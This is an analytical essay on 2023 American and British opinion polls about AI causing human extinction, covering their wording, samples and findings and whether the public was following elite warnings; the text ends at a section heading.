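# Polls on AI extinction risk in 2023, and whether the public was following elites

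## What happened in 2023, and what could explain the public's concern?

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of opinion polls in the spring of 2023. On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Here, "extinction concern" means the share of respondents who say they are very or somewhat concerned or worried that AI could end the human race.

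It is puzzling that nearly half of the people YouGov polled said they were concerned about AI causing human extinction, because the subject was so new to most people. ChatGPT, which brought AI into ordinary conversation, was four months old. Six weeks after the poll, Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that the Senate could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Presumably few of the people polled had ever read an argument for why a computer program might kill everyone.

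Prominent scientists and company heads began to warn publicly of the danger during those same months, and the press reported their warnings. Perhaps the public picked up the worry from them. But people may also have been uneasy about thinking machines for years before pollsters asked, or they may have tried ChatGPT and drawn their own conclusions.

### Events from November 2022 to May 2023

Most of the evidence on these explanations depends on what came before what. Six events matter:

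- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in everyday language. OpenAI (2022) let anyone use it free of charge during a trial period, and HISTORY.com's editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, describe record-breaking growth.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, an event that Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, reported the same day. OpenAI put its score on a simulated bar exam in about the top 10% of test takers, where the previous model had come in about the bottom 10%.
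- 22 March 2023: this is the date on the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signers asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. News coverage followed a week later. On 29 March Kahn (2023), writing in the magazine *Fortune*, counted more than 1,100 signers, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.
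- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid the ground for current AI, announced that he had left Google. His stated reason, which DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes, was to be able to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked for regulation.
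- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placing that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers from the field. Hinton and Altman were among them.

The warnings differed in how plainly they mentioned extinction. The signers of the pause letter did not use the word. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but also wrote about propaganda and lost jobs. Hinton spoke mostly of fake images, jobs and machines becoming smarter than people, although Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) also reported his view that AI might one day get rid of humanity. At the Senate hearing,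 the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an earlier line of Altman's that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman replied that he most feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and did not mention extinction.

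The heads of the leading AI companies signed the CAIS statement, which used the word "extinction". It came eight weeks after 46% of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned, so it cannot have produced that figure. If elites did produce it, they most likely did so through the pause letter, which had been in the news for five days at the time of the poll, or through warnings from earlier years.

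### Elites and their cues

In political science, an elite is a person or body whose public statements reach many people and are taken seriously, such as a politician, a scientist, a company head or a major news outlet. An elite cue is a signal of where an elite stands, which people can use to form a view without studying the issue. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks may hear that Hinton, who helped invent them, is frightened, and conclude that there is reason to be. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, call such a cue "a convenient shortcut", since most people would rather spend their time on things other than learning about public questions. Elite cue-taking is when people form or change an opinion because of where they think elites stand.

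Most warnings include an argument, and people can respond to that or to who is giving the warning. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, found in two experiments that people who had some information about a policy responded to that information at least as much as to cues from their party's leaders, but added that people rarely have such information. In the spring of 2023 hardly anyone had much information about AI, which is a reason to expect that who gave the warnings mattered a good deal.

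News coverage can also influence the public without persuading anyone. Repeated reporting on AI may raise its salience, meaning how readily the issue comes to mind and how highly people rank it against other issues. Researchers call it agenda-setting when coverage changes which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues.

### Who answers the polls

For a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from the population, which makes it possible to calculate the sampling error. In the United States, pollsters now usually do this by drawing home addresses at random from a postal list and inviting the residents to join an online survey panel. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers who join through advertisements, reward sites or the pollster's own sign-up page. The pollster then weights their answers so that the group resembles the population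 in age, sex, education and similar traits.

YouGov describes its panel as opt-in. According to YouGov's *Daily results*, the company asks a large sample of its panelists three or four topical questions on most weekdays, and the 3 April question was one of these. If the 20,810 respondents had been drawn at random, the margin of error would have been about 0.7 percentage points, but that figure covers only random sampling error. If volunteers differ from everyone else in a way the weights miss, surveying more volunteers does not correct the bias.

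Researchers have measured the typical size of such errors for factual questions. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 study that gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, nearly 30,000 people in all, and compared the answers with 28 official statistics. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30 the opt-in error was about 11 points, so opt-in polls may be especially unreliable for measuring how worried young adults are about AI.

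Much of the error seemed to come from "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability-based panels. The problem persists. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), one of three screening methods, matching respondents to voter records, made the estimates worse because it removed genuine respondents.

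If 8% of YouGov's sample gave bogus answers and all of them claimed to be concerned, the figure among everyone else would still be about 41%. Pew did not name the firms it tested, so its numbers shouldn't be read as a measurement of YouGov, but errors of this size would explain only a small part of the 46%. General worry about AI was also high in a probability sample. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,201 adults from its address-based panel in the summer of 2023, and 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That question is much broader than one about extinction.

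### Three explanations and what each predicts

If people followed elites and the media, concern should climb after widely covered warnings, and it should climb most among those who follow the news and trust the speakers. Guisinger and Saunders tested when such messages shift opinion. In nine survey experiments on international issues, they presented a widely held expert view and varied whether it came from an unaffiliated expert, a Republican or a Democrat. Any messenger could shift opinion where many people did not yet share the experts' view and the parties were not far apart. Where the parties had already split, the unaffiliated expert lost influence and the effect depended mainly on the messenger's party. AI in early 2023 looks like an issue on which the parties had not yet split and many people did not yet share the experts' view, which would have given scientists and company heads an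 unusually good chance to shift opinion.

The prior-worry explanation is that the public's concern came from beliefs people already held. The most similar theory in political science is the "bottom-up" theory of Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, which the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* summarises. Kertzer and Zeitzoff showed about 4,500 Americans made-up news articles about foreign policy and varied the positions they attributed to party leaders and to other survey respondents. People's existing outlook on foreign affairs influenced their views more than either. It is less clear whether the public had such a settled outlook on AI, but decades of films about rebellious machines, or a general distrust of technology, might have had a similar effect. If this explanation is right, concern about extinction should have been high before ChatGPT appeared, and the events of 2023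 should have added little.

Direct experience of chatbots could explain the public's concern without older fears of AI or warnings from famous people. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem or a legal letter and gets a good one in seconds might wonder where the technology will lead. If so, concern should have risen with chatbot use from December 2022 onwards, and changed little among people who had never used a chatbot or seen one used.

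| | Following elites and the media | Prior worry | Direct reaction to chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does concern rise? | After widely covered warnings: from late March 2023, and again in May and June | Hardly at all in 2023; it was already high | From ChatGPT's release, before the warnings, and then as use spreads |
| Who becomes concerned? | People who follow the news and trust the speakers | People with older fears of technology or catastrophe, whatever news they follow | People who have used a chatbot or seen what it can do |
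| Does naming an elite change answers? | Yes, unless most respondents have already heard the warning | Very little | Very little; time with a chatbot should do more |
| Do parties divide? | Only once party leaders take opposite sides | Only where they already differed before 2023 | Only as far as their supporters use chatbots differently |

Timing is one of the weaker tests because the events came so close together. The first reports of the pause letter appeared only fifteen days after the release of GPT-4. In Britain, YouGov (2023) had asked people since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in the weeks around the CAIS statement. YouGov mentions both ChatGPT and the statement in explaining the rise, but their effects can't be separated using two polls taken about fifteen months apart.

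Experiments that name an elite avoid the problem of timing, but a null result is hard to interpret. As Guisinger and Saunders point out, a cue may have little effect because it is weak, or because opinion has already moved and cannot move further. Many participants in an experiment from 2026 that tells people about Hinton's fears may have known of them for three years. A positive result shows that elites can move opinion, but not whether they did so in 2023.

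Agreement between Democrats and Republicans is consistent with every column of the table. A split would be more informative, especially if it appeared after party leaders had taken sides.

### Concern that the questions themselves produced

A fourth possibility is that much of the concern did not exist until a pollster asked about it. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude if the person had no opinion beforehand. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction might see a list running from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", find the subject alarming when put that way, and pick an answer near the top.

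YouGov found a sign of this in its own results. In a second survey, on 7–11 April 2023, it first asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about particular causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race is also concerned that the human race will end. YouGov concluded that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

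On this view, concern about extinction should vary with the wording and format of the question. It should be much lower when people have to name the causes of extinction themselves (an unaided question) than when the pollster names AI for them (an aided one). It should also appear at its full level the first time anyone asks, whatever the year. The same would be expected if people were already worried, so a high figure from 2015 would fit both explanations. Evidence that people thought about the danger when no pollster had raised it would help tell them apart.

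### How the explanations can combine

These explanations are compatible, and some contribute to others. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The recent pace of AI had changed his mind, so people alarmed by his warning were reacting indirectly to the technology. Long-standing unease can make a new warning easier to accept, and a question that names AI may bring out a real worry that people seldom think about.

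Influence may also have run from the public to elites. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and presented the statement as affirming "growing public sentiment". News of such polls could in turn have influenced the public. Americans who read in April 2023 that nearly half the country feared extinction from AI received a cue from other Americans. Kertzer and Zeitzoff found that telling people what other respondents thought consistently changed their answers, while telling them party leaders' positions did so on only some issues.

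## What did the 2023 polls ask, and what did they find?

At least a dozen polls in 2023 asked Americans or Britons about AI as a danger to humanity, and their headline results ranged from 4% to 86%. Some pollsters asked how worried people were, others asked how likely people thought extinction was, and others asked whether people agreed with a statement someone else had written.

### Public First's polls in March

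Monmouth University ran the earliest of these polls, by telephone, in January. The next came from Public First, a British research firm, which polled about 2,000 adults in the UK and 2,050 in the US. Murphy (2023) published the tables in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 30 March, one day after the pause letter reached the news, so the respondents had almost certainly answered before hearing of it.

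Public First asked people to choose, from a list, the probability that an advanced AI would cause human extinction within the next hundred years. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports that about half of the British respondents chose a figure below 1%, and 21% chose 10% or more. In the US, the median answer was 1%, the third-lowest of six options, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024.

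Public First then asked the Americans who had answered "less than 1%" for their reasons. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation. That justifies worrying more about other threats, but it hardly suggests that AI is safe.

Public First (2023) weighted its American sample by age, gender, race, education and state. Given a list of seven dangers for the next fifty years, 56% of respondents said they were worried about AI, but only 28% saw a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown of civilisation. AI ranked sixth of the seven for worry and last for the risk of a breakdown. A newspaper could accurately have reported either that most Americans were worried about AI or that half of them put the chance of extinction at 1% or less.

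British opinion was similarly mixed. When Public First asked about the risks of advanced AI, 29% named "trying to take over or destroy human civilisation" as an important one, behind unemployment (49%) and more dangerous military robots (39%). However, more people thought advanced AI would make them safer (32%) than less safe (18%), and more said they felt curious about AI (46%) than scared (17%).

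### YouGov's two polls in April

Of the 20,810 adults in YouGov's poll of 3 April, 19% were very concerned that AI might end the human race, 27% were somewhat concerned, 23% were not very concerned and 17% were not concerned at all. Another 13% were not sure.

Before the extinction question, YouGov asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether respondents would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the pause question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Reading this might well have led people to report more concern about extinction.

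After comments in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a revised poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It made four main changes:

- YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question to after the questions on extinction.
- It began by asking how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about that.
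- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern. People who answered "impossible", about 10% of the sample, skipped the concern question.
- It asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. Some of these came from an earlier poll in which people had named causes in their own words.

The result was almost the same, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. YouGov mentions that another company, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question.

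The match matters because the most obvious objection to the first poll was the order of its questions. If the pause question had frightened people into saying they were concerned, the figure should have dropped once YouGov moved it, and dropped further once people could dismiss the idea as impossible. But YouGov changed several things at once, and starting with questions about the end of humanity might have made people gloomier, cancelling out the effect of the new order. The margin of error was about 3 points, so YouGov could also have missed a small effect. And the pause letter was still recent news, so some respondents had probably come across its warning outside the survey. The second poll makes it unlikely that the pause question alone produced most of the 46%, but it doesn't show what people would have said without the letter.

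AI ranked fifth among the nine threats in the poll by the share of respondents who were at least somewhat concerned about it ending humanity. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons and as many about a world war, followed by 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. Fewer were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) or an alien invasion (25%) than about AI. Since a quarter expressed concern even about aliens, people probably don't need to be very worried about a threat to say they are "somewhat concerned".

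People were not always more concerned about the threats they thought more likely. While 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, against 44% for AI, fewer people were concerned about an act of God than about AI. AI ranked only seventh on likelihood.

Adults under 30 were the most concerned about AI ending humanity, with 60% at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But the age gap was about as large for extinction from any cause (62% against 29%), so it may have little to do with AI. Pew has also found that errors in opt-in samples are largest for adults under 30.

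### Rethink Priorities on worry and likelihood

On 14 April, three days after YouGov finished its second poll, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) pointed out that someone who says they are "concerned" about extinction might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. The survey therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately.

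They recruited people through Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies for pay. They described the survey only as one about current attitudes, so that people with a special interest in AI would not be more likely to join. They then used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and weighted the estimate for each kind of person by that group's share of the US population. This can correct for having too many graduates in the sample, for example, but not for differences between volunteers and other people with the same traits.

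Pollsters asked adults how much they worried in their daily lives about "the negative effects" AI could have on their own lives or on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so presumably even fewer regularly worried about extinction.

Elsey and Moss asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years, whereas YouGov had set no time limit. An estimated 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely".

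They also asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction from five named causes and "some other cause". Only 4% chose AI, the fewest for any of the five. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic (8%). The 4% is consistent with YouGov's 46%, since a person can be very concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely.

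Elsey and Moss considered whether people were hiding their real views, perhaps for fear of sounding unhinged. They asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, on the theory that people will attribute to others a belief they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both somewhat above the 9% who said so themselves. The gap might indicate under-reporting, but people may just be bad at guessing what others think.

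Nor did the respondents see AI as mainly harmful. An estimated 48% expected it to do more good than harm, and 31% the reverse.

### Reuters/Ipsos in May

The next widely reported figure was higher. Ipsos surveyed 4,415 US adults online for Reuters on 9–15 May, and *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (Reuters, 2023) reported that 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure.

It is less clear what the 61% agreed with. Reuters wrote in one place that they believed AI "could threaten civilisation" and in another that it "poses risks to humanity". AI Impacts quotes a fuller summary, in which AI might have effects that nobody can control and that are "so harmful that it would risk humankind's future". The claim that AI might do this is weaker than the headline's claim that it "threatens humanity's future". In the same poll, 67% agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences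 beyond human control, and 52% agreed that AI was bad for humanity.

Ipsos finished interviewing the day before Altman's Senate testimony and two weeks after Hinton announced that he had left Google. The results came out the day after the testimony, when AI was already in the news. In the Reuters article, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, described public perception as consistent with the need for action. The 61% that the Center for AI Safety cited alongside the CAIS statement two weeks later evidently came from this poll.

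A Quinnipiac University telephone poll, which AI Impacts dates to 22 May, produced a fairly similar result without asking people to agree or disagree with a claim. Of 1,819 adults, 54% said AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% said it would benefit humanity.

### Reactions to the CAIS statement

Two pollsters asked the public about the CAIS statement within days of its publication. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of 2,000 adult citizens on 1–5 June, 55% agreed with the statement and 18% disagreed. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 adults on 2–3 June, using the same methods as in April, and estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

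Rethink Priorities also asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, and a minority who gave very high numbers raised the mean to 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say zero. Public First had found a median of 1% in the US when it asked about a slightly longer period and gave people a list of options. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) describes such estimates as very sensitive to how pollsters frame the question.

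Daily worry, however, barely changed between April and June. In June, 68% said they worried only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no change. The seven weeks between the polls included Hinton's departure from Google, Altman's testimony and the CAIS statement. The small change is some evidence that these warnings did not have a large effect on people's everyday feelings, although news of the CAIS statement had only three or four days to spread before the June poll.

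### Why some people disagreed with the statement

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers in their own words. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments by theme, and a second reviewed the sorting. A comment could count under more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
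|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common complaint was that AI was not as serious as nuclear war or a pandemic, though several of the people who wrote this added that it still deserved attention. Others accepted that AI might become dangerous but thought it was much too early to worry. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity.

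Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed said outright that AI would not cause extinction. So the 26% who disagreed in the June poll does not measure the share of Americans who dismissed the danger. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed, but noted that many just repeated that AI was a risk, as one would expect from people who had not thought about it much.

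The comments may also help explain an apparent conflict in the age results. In April, YouGov found that young adults were the most concerned about AI ending humanity, but in June Rethink Priorities estimated that 18- to 24-year-olds were the most likely to reject the CAIS statement. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half, and climate change came up often. Young people could be worried about AI and still object to a list of global priorities that left out climate change. This is a guess based on a small, unweighted sample, and respondents may not have given their real reasons.

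### The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a repeated survey of how Americans regard AI systems, particularly ones that might have feelings. AIMS stands for Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) argue that people who expect sentient AI soon may treat the systems they already use differently, for instance by trusting them too much.

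The institute surveyed 1,169 US adults between April and June 2023, and another 1,099 in a supplement that ended in July. The supplement added questions on existential risk, safety and regulation (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). According to a summary of both surveys, also titled *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's) would arrive in two years and superintelligence in five, leaving out people who said never.

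These guesses are surprising next to Rethink Priorities' April poll, in which only 9% thought extinction from AI even moderately likely within 10 years. If both results are right, many Americans expected superintelligence within a few years but didn't expect it to kill them. Another possibility is that people gave quick answers about terms they had rarely heard. AI Impacts leans toward this second explanation, calling five years for human-level AI implausibly short given that most people did not expect AI to take over their own jobs soon.

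### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The highest figures of the year came from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023 to advocate AI regulation. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute said it wanted "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and to use its polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

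YouGov carried out the institute's first poll on 18–21 July, among 1,001 US voters. The announcement says at the top that 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but gives 86% further down. The detailed results in AI Impacts' list show that 86% is correct, since 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Another 7% thought it not at all likely. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* also reported 86%, but the AI Policy Institute has kept 83% on its home page.

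The announcement also mistakenly combined figures from two questions when it said that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. On one question, voters chose slowing down over speeding up by 72% to 12%. On the other, after brief arguments, they chose going "slowly and deliberately" over speeding up by 82% to 8%. Neither mistake changes the general picture, but the detailed results are a more reliable source for the figures than the announcement.

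A more important problem is the claim that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov had asked how concerned they were about this, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. So the 76% measures concern about extinction, and the natural comparison is with the 46% YouGov found in April. But the institute's scale had three levels of concern and one option for people who were not concerned, while YouGov's April scale had two of each. Only 43% of the voters in the institute's poll chose one of the top two levels.

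In the same survey, 70% of voters agreed with the CAIS statement and 11% disagreed. That is well above the 55% and 59% who agreed in June. A second August release, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes, international standards*, reported support for particular laws, based on the same July interviews.

YouGov interviewed another 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute on 2–6 September. The results, published in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, are mostly about policy. The published finding closest to extinction is a choice between two priorities: 46% of voters wanted to focus on powerful unknown threats from AI, and 22% on weaker threats that were already known. "Powerful unknown threats" could mean almost anything, so this is weak evidence of their views on extinction.

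YouGov did the interviewing for the institute's polls, and the detailed results are public. The institute's purpose does not make the numbers false, but the institute chose the questions and decided which answers to announce, and its summaries sometimes claimed more than the answers supported. AI Impacts calls the institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and adds that Public First and Rethink Priorities may have agendas too, though Rethink Priorities published some of the lowest figures of the year.

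### Late 2023, and how far the figures spread

British polls gave lower figures than most of the American ones. In the YouGov poll where 17% of Britons chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and 29% pandemics. In Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), from November, 19% of 5,098 people aged 16 and over thought it likely that AI would lead to human extinction, and 54% thought it unlikely.

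On 20 November, YouGov repeated its original April question with 1,989 US adults. According to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, for a total of 43%. After a summer of warnings from scientists and company heads, concern about extinction on this question was slightly lower than in April.

The table below gives the main result of each poll. The American figures on extinction range from 4%, the share who thought AI was the most likely cause, to 76%, the share who were at least somewhat concerned.

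| Poll | Dates in 2023 | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, US | March | 2,052 adults | Chance of extinction from AI within 100 years | Median 1% |
| Dupont and colleagues, UK | March | 2,000 adults | The same | About half below 1%; 21% at 10% or more |
| YouGov, US | 3 April | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
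| YouGov, US | 7–11 April | 1,000 citizens | The same, with new order and screening | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Elsey and Moss, US | 14 April | 2,444 adults | Likelihood of extinction from AI | 9% at least moderately likely in 10 years; 22% in 50 |
| Elsey and Moss, US | 14 April | 2,444 adults | Single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% chose AI |
| *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (AIMS), US | April–July | 1,169 and 1,099 adults | Years until superintelligence | Median 5, leaving out "never" |
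| Reuters/Ipsos, US | 9–15 May | 4,415 adults | Whether AI could put humanity's future at risk | 61% agreed |
| Quinnipiac, US | May | 1,819 adults | Whether AI is a danger or a benefit to humanity | 54% danger; 31% benefit |
| YouGov, Britain | Around 30 May | British adults | Up to three likely causes of extinction | 17% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov, US | 1–5 June | 2,000 citizens | The CAIS statement | 55% agreed; 18% disagreed |
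| Rethink Priorities, US | 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | The CAIS statement | 59% agreed; 26% disagreed |
| Rethink Priorities, US | 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 15% |
| AI Policy Institute, US | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Concern about AI as a threat to human existence | 76% at least somewhat concerned |
| AI Policy Institute, US | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Likelihood that AI accidentally causes a catastrophe | 86% at least somewhat likely |
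| AI Policy Institute, US | 2–6 September | 1,118 voters | Which threats from AI to focus on | 46% powerful unknown ones; 22% weaker known ones |
| Ipsos, UK | Published November | 5,098 people aged 16+ | Likelihood that AI leads to extinction | 19% likely; 54% unlikely |
| YouGov, US | 20 November | 1,989 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

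## What do answers about AI extinction measure?

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Days later, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Both results can be correct, but only if at least 18% of adults (the 46% minus the 28% who worried more) were concerned about extinction from AI while worrying little or not at all about its effects on their daily lives.

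### Likelihood, severity, worry and rank

A pollster who asks about AI and extinction may be measuring how likely people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, how often they worry about it, or how they rank it against other threats. The same person can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Someone who puts the chance at 1%, the median answer in Public First's American poll, could reasonably be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks extinction is certain but a million years away might not be concerned at all.

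YouGov's question about concern combines how likely people think a threat is with how bad they think it would be, and perhaps with how anxious they feel. That may be why more people thought an act of God was likely to end humanity than were concerned about it. Some believers presumably expect such an end and don't regard it as a disaster.

"Concerned" is also a mild word. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens, people could tick any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. About twice as many ticked "concerned" (47%) as "scared" (23%).

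Daily worry seems to have more to do with ordinary harms than with extinction. Elsey and Moss found in their April survey that worry was most closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good. Expecting extinction within 50 years was a weaker predictor, and expecting AI to become more intelligent than people was weaker still. They suggest that people find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of humanity, but add that answers to the question about good and harm may reflect every kind of complaint about AI.

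Ranking questions, such as the one in which 4% chose AI as the single most likely cause of extinction, measure something different again, because a threat's rank also depends on the other threats.

### People who had no opinion before the poll

The idea of the non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that many survey answers don't reflect a settled view. He used a study that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people changed sides so often and with so little pattern that many seemed to be answering almost at random. Other researchers later blamed vague questions for much of this instability. Running Converse's test on AI would require questioning the same people twice, but YouGov asked a new sample when it repeated its question in November 2023.

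Some indirect evidence comes from Monmouth University, however, which interviewed a probability sample of 805 adults by telephone in late January 2023. Of these, 9% had never heard of the term "artificial intelligence", and 13% had read or heard nothing about recent developments in it. The interviewers then asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In response, 55% said they were very or somewhat worried, and the share who said they didn't know rounded to zero.

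Monmouth's interviewers accepted "don't know" but did not offer it. When YouGov listed "not sure" as an option on 3 April, 13% chose it. So at least some of Monmouth's respondents probably made up an answer, as people tend to when an interviewer is waiting on the phone.

This matters because guesses would not cancel out. Both pollsters offered two answers on the worried side and two on the unworried side. If everyone picked one of the four at random, half would count as worried, which is uncomfortably close to both 46% and 55%.

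### Agreement and careless answers

People who are confused or have no opinion also tend to answer positively, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. Pew Research Center (2024) gives this as a reason to avoid agree-or-disagree questions. The bias probably increased agreement in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 61% agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk, and in the polls where majorities agreed with the CAIS statement. But the effect may not have been large, since 54% called AI a danger in Quinnipiac's poll, which did not ask whether people agreed.

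YouGov did not ask people to agree with a statement, so agreement bias in the strict sense should affect its 46% less. Careless respondents, who click through opt-in surveys to collect a reward, are a bigger worry.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tried to catch bogus respondents in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media site that does not exist. Overall, 18% answered yes to at least one trap question. The survey also asked fifteen ordinary yes/no questions, and 7% of adults said yes to ten or more of them. That share fell to 1% once Mercer removed everyone who had answered yes to a trap question.

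YouGov's second April poll allows a rough check of the same kind. One in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction, including an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. Some of them may be anxious people who answered sincerely. If none were, removing them would cut concern about AI from 46% to 40%, and concern about aliens from 25% to about 17%. Careless answers of this kind therefore inflate the figure for AI by at most about six points.

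### Does naming a cause create concern?

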